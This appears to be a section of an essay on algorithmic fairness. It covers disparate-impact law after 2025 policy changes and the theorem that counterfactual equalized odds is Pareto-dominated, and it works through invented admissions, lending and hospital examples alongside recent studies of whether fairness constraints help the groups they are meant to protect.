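A policy can cause a disparity between groups even when group membership has no effect on the prediction. Suppose a landlord uses a lottery that rejects 30% of applicants in each of two groups, then replaces it with a program that rejects everyone under 25. In group 1, 40% of applicants are under 25, compared with 20% in group 0, and group membership has no effect on anyone's age. Switching to the program causes a 20-point difference in rejection rates. But because there is no causal path from group membership to the prediction, a causal analysis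 would classify the whole difference as spurious.

We can test whether the policy caused the disparity by comparing what happens with and without the program. This does not require imagining any applicant as a member of another group, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objections do not apply. The decomposition could still be useful later in such a case, when the landlord tries to justify the policy and the court considers whether a less harmful one would serve the same purpose.

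Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. Neither action repealed a statute. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot overturn the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Fair Housing Act. Employees and tenants can still bring their own lawsuits under those laws.

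Defendants who object to a court's risk score have fewer options. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact. They depended on agencies to enforce the rules that the Justice Department has now withdrawn. They can still bring a constitutional claim, but *McCleskey* requires them to prove a discriminatory purpose, and an error-rate gap does not prove one even if we know which causal paths produced it.

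## Whether enforcing causal versions of the criterion helps the people it protects

Lawmakers could forbid error-rate gaps without settling what those gaps prove. In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel mention a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Even if unequal error rates are unfair, such a law could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because institutions would have to change their decisions to comply.

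Nilforoshan and colleagues studied this risk in a paper that won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine learning conference ICML. The paper covers both families of causal criteria described earlier, including counterfactual fairness from the first and counterfactual equalized odds from the second. Its main example is a college that cannot admit everyone, where the potential outcome is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the college to admit the same share of would-be graduates from each racial group. It also requires the share admitted among applicants who would not graduate to be the same across groups.

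### Pareto dominance in a small example

Members of an admissions committee may all want more graduates and more diversity but disagree about how to weigh them. One policy Pareto dominates another if no member thinks it is worse and at least one thinks it is better. It strongly dominates the other if every member prefers it.

In an invented example, a college has 200 places and wants to admit more students from group 1.

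| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 stronger applicants | 70% would graduate | 90% would graduate |
| 100 weaker applicants | 30% would graduate | 10% would graduate |

Half of each group would graduate, but the college can predict graduation more accurately in group 0. If it admits the stronger applicants from both groups, it admits 90% of would-be graduates in group 0 and only 70% in group 1. To satisfy counterfactual equalized odds while losing the fewest graduates, it must replace 25 of the stronger applicants in group 0 with 25 weaker ones.

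| Policy | Admitted from group 1 | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Admit all the stronger applicants | 100 | 160 |
| Satisfy counterfactual equalized odds | 100 | 140 |
| Admit 90 stronger applicants from group 0, and 100 stronger and 10 weaker from group 1 | 110 | 154 |

The last policy strongly dominates the one that satisfies the criterion, because it produces more graduates and more diversity. Hardt and colleagues could reply that losing 20 graduates gives the college a reason to learn more about applicants in group 1. Until the college does so, 25 strong applicants in group 0 lose their places and nobody in group 1 gains one.

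### The theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every population, some other policy strongly dominates any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Committee members agree about which applicants are worth admitting if there is room, and they rank applicants within each group in the same order. They may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups.
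- It must be possible for each group to contain applicants worth admitting.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so no large cluster of applicants has exactly the same value. The invented example ignores this condition to keep the arithmetic simple.

The proof begins with the fact that an undominated policy must admit the applicants above a cutoff set for each group. Otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group, which every member would prefer. With two groups, the college must choose two cutoffs. Both are fixed once it has to fill exactly the available places and admit equal shares of would-be graduates from each group. The shares admitted among everyone else will then be equal only by coincidence.

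"Almost every" has a precise meaning here. If there are finitely many types of applicant, we can represent a population as a point in space whose coordinates are the proportions of each type. The populations the theorem doesn't apply to have zero volume in that space, just as a line has no area. Nilforoshan and colleagues use a generalization called prevalence to cover infinitely many types. The exceptions include populations in which the groups are exactly alike. If the groups are *nearly* alike, the theorem still applies, but the loss may be tiny.

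They prove similar results for principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and ordinary equalized odds. The general theorem does not cover criteria that impose only one condition, such as equal false positive rates, because two cutoffs can be enough to meet that condition and fill the available places.

### The admissions simulation

Nilforoshan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with room for half of them. A third belonged to a target group with fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test scores. The researchers valued each admission at the applicant's chance of graduating, plus 0.25 for members of the target group, and calculated the highest-value policy that satisfied each criterion. For each of these policies, another policy would have admitted more of the target group and produced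 more graduates.

Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave everyone a 50% chance of admission. The criterion requires each applicant's chance to equal the average chance they would have had as a member of the other group. If the applicants with the highest chance could have had any test score in the other group, that average includes all its members, and it can equal the highest chance only if every member has that chance. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

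The simulation's equations imply that the lottery would admit about 16,700 people from the target group and produce about 31,000 graduates. The college could admit just as many from the target group, and produce more graduates, by taking the half of each group most likely to graduate.

The lottery result depends on how race affects test scores. If race changed everyone's score by the same amount, two cutoffs could undo the effect, as in the earlier blood-marker example. Silva points out that counterfactual fairness lets a predictor use variables such as test scores to infer background factors, and that it limits the predictor without specifying what it should optimize. These points defend the definition, but they do not help a college whose data are too poor to reveal those factors.

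Even leaving sex out of a risk tool, the simplest way to limit its effect, can hurt women. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men with the same score. A court that used one cutoff for both sexes would therefore hold women to a stricter standard.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes that committee members care about who is admitted and not about equal error rates for their own sake. A member might think that applicants who would graduate if admitted deserve the same chance of admission whatever their race, and be willing to have fewer graduates to achieve that. The theorem also does not cover committees whose members disagree about how to rank applicants within a group, for example because some favor those who would benefit most from college.

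Its conditions fit courts less well than colleges. Judges may disagree about how dangerous a defendant must be to justify detention, and therefore about who is worth detaining. Without that agreement or a fixed number of places to fill, a policy has two cutoffs to set and only two conditions to meet. For some populations, an undominated policy could then satisfy counterfactual equalized odds.

Another limit is that the proof requires the value of admitting someone to depend only on that person's features, whereas a committee may value test scores only because they predict graduation. Corbett-Davies and Goel say the general result remains unproved for such preferences, although they prove it for one family of distributions. The law may also rule out the better policy. The theorem allows a college to set a different cutoff for each race, but in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly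 considering race in admissions.

Regulators often allow a small gap instead of requiring exact equality. Corbett-Davies and Goel say the spirit of their critique still applies, but the theorem covers only exact equality. In the invented college, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points in each rate raises the number of graduates from 140 to 145, and the loss disappears only when the allowed gap reaches 20 points. If the groups differed less, a 5-point limit might not reduce the number of graduates.

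The theorem is about enforcing a criterion, not using it in an audit. An auditor could find the 20-point gap in the invented college, trace it to poor information about group 1, and recommend better tests without taking away anyone's place. The theorem still matters to the auditor, because if nearly all undominated policies have unequal error rates, a gap is weak evidence that a policy is bad. An audit becomes enforcement if a regulator punishes every gap, since the college can then avoid punishment by admitting weaker applicants.

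### A health program and the wrong yardstick

Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example using data that closely imitate the hospital records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients. A program for patients with complex needs has room for about 1,000 people, and a tool predicts which patients will be among the most expensive tenth.

| | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
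| No constraint | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained tool missed a smaller share of high-cost Black patients. Equalizing the rates meant raising the enrollment threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern reversed, and the same constraint enrolled more Black patients. A hospital could choose to enforce the criterion only where it helps the minority, but Corbett-Davies and Goel see no reason to prefer the policy that equalizes error rates to others that also enroll more Black patients.

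This example tests only half of equalized odds, and it measures errors against spending. Among patients with the same predicted chance of high costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care. The loss of 11 high-cost patients under the constraint is therefore a poor measure of how many sick people it excluded.

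Defenders of fairness constraints also argue that the constraints can be compatible with accuracy. Anthis and Veitch showed that a fair predictor can be the most accurate one in an unbiased population. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend a result by Blum and Stangl. They prove that enforcing equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) on biased data can recover the best classifier for the true data.

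In an invented example, two groups each have 50 loan applicants with strong finances, of whom 90% would repay, and 50 with weak finances, of whom 10% would. The records for group 1 wrongly list a random 60% of repayers as defaulters, so its applicants with strong finances seem to repay only 36% of the time. A lender who trusts the records approves nobody in group 1.

| Approved | Mistakes according to the records | Actual mistakes |
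|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants in group 0 only | 30 | 60 |
| Strong applicants in both groups | 44 | 20 |

Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of recorded repayers in each group. Approving the strong applicants in both groups is the most accurate way to do that, even when accuracy is measured against the biased records. The constraint appears to add 14 mistakes when judged by those records, but it actually prevents 40.

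Sharma and Deshpande's result holds only if the best classifier for the true data is already fair and the bias stays within certain limits. The invented groups meet the first condition because they differ only in the errors in their records. Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem applies to populations whose groups really differ. A lender deciding whether to enforce equal error rates therefore needs to know how much of the difference between groups would remain if the records were correct.

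Few data sets include both biased and unbiased outcomes. *ABCFair* (2024) uses one that covers school performance. Fairer methods were less accurate when judged by the biased outcomes used for training, but more accurate when judged by the unbiased ones. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calculates the accuracy lost by removing the effect of each causal path and finds that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension" in a range of real data sets. If the recorded outcomes in those data sets are biased, some of that loss may not be real.

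### Recent evidence about outcomes

Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide more evidence about how fairness constraints affect predictions than about how they affect people. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusted the thresholds of existing models in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and health care. Where the gap in positive predictions between groups was above 20 percentage points, the adjustment reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases. The five failures reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data. Where the gap was below 5 points, the adjustment increased disparity in 3 of 4 cases. The study measures disparity and accuracy, so it cannot show whether anyone was better off.

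Closing an error-rate gap may also make little difference to patients. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* compares two versions of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections, with and without race as an input. The versions differed significantly on equal opportunity but were similar in how evenly they benefited different patient groups. The study estimated these benefits using a simplified model of treatment with assumed values for each outcome, and did not follow real patients.

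Other studies find that reducing disparities can lower the benefits people receive. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a study of environmental policy, found that a low-disparity policy gave subgroups less benefit than they could have had. To guarantee one group the benefit it would get from the welfare-maximizing policy at a 20% budget, the budget had to be at least 30%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that enforcing equal predictive values on COMPAS data led to a larger share of non-white defendants being detained. Neither study enforced equal error rates, but both show that a constraint can reduce a disparity without helping the disadvantaged group.

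Group averages can also hide people who never benefit. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) finds that in the "Equality of Opportunity" scenarios of its long-run lending simulation, roughly a quarter of one group and a fifth of the other never receive a loan. Changing the fairness constraint affected how many loans each group received but not this pattern.

A randomized trial in a working system would be much stronger evidence. A health network could randomly assign similar clinics to use an unconstrained tool, one that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, or one designed to improve health directly, with the same number of program places per patient at each clinic. Researchers would follow all patients, including those the program turned away, and measure their health instead of their spending. If Black patients were sicker at the clinics with the constrained tool than at the others, that would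 be strong evidence against enforcing the criterion there, while better health would make the case for enforcement much stronger.

The trial should last long enough to test Hardt and colleagues' claim that the constraint gives institutions a reason to collect better data. If clinics using the constrained tool began ordering more informative tests for the patients whose outcomes it predicted least accurately, a short-term loss could become a gain. Courts could run a similar trial, as Dane County did when it randomized whether a judge saw a risk score, but they would need to count days in jail and lost jobs as well as new arrests.
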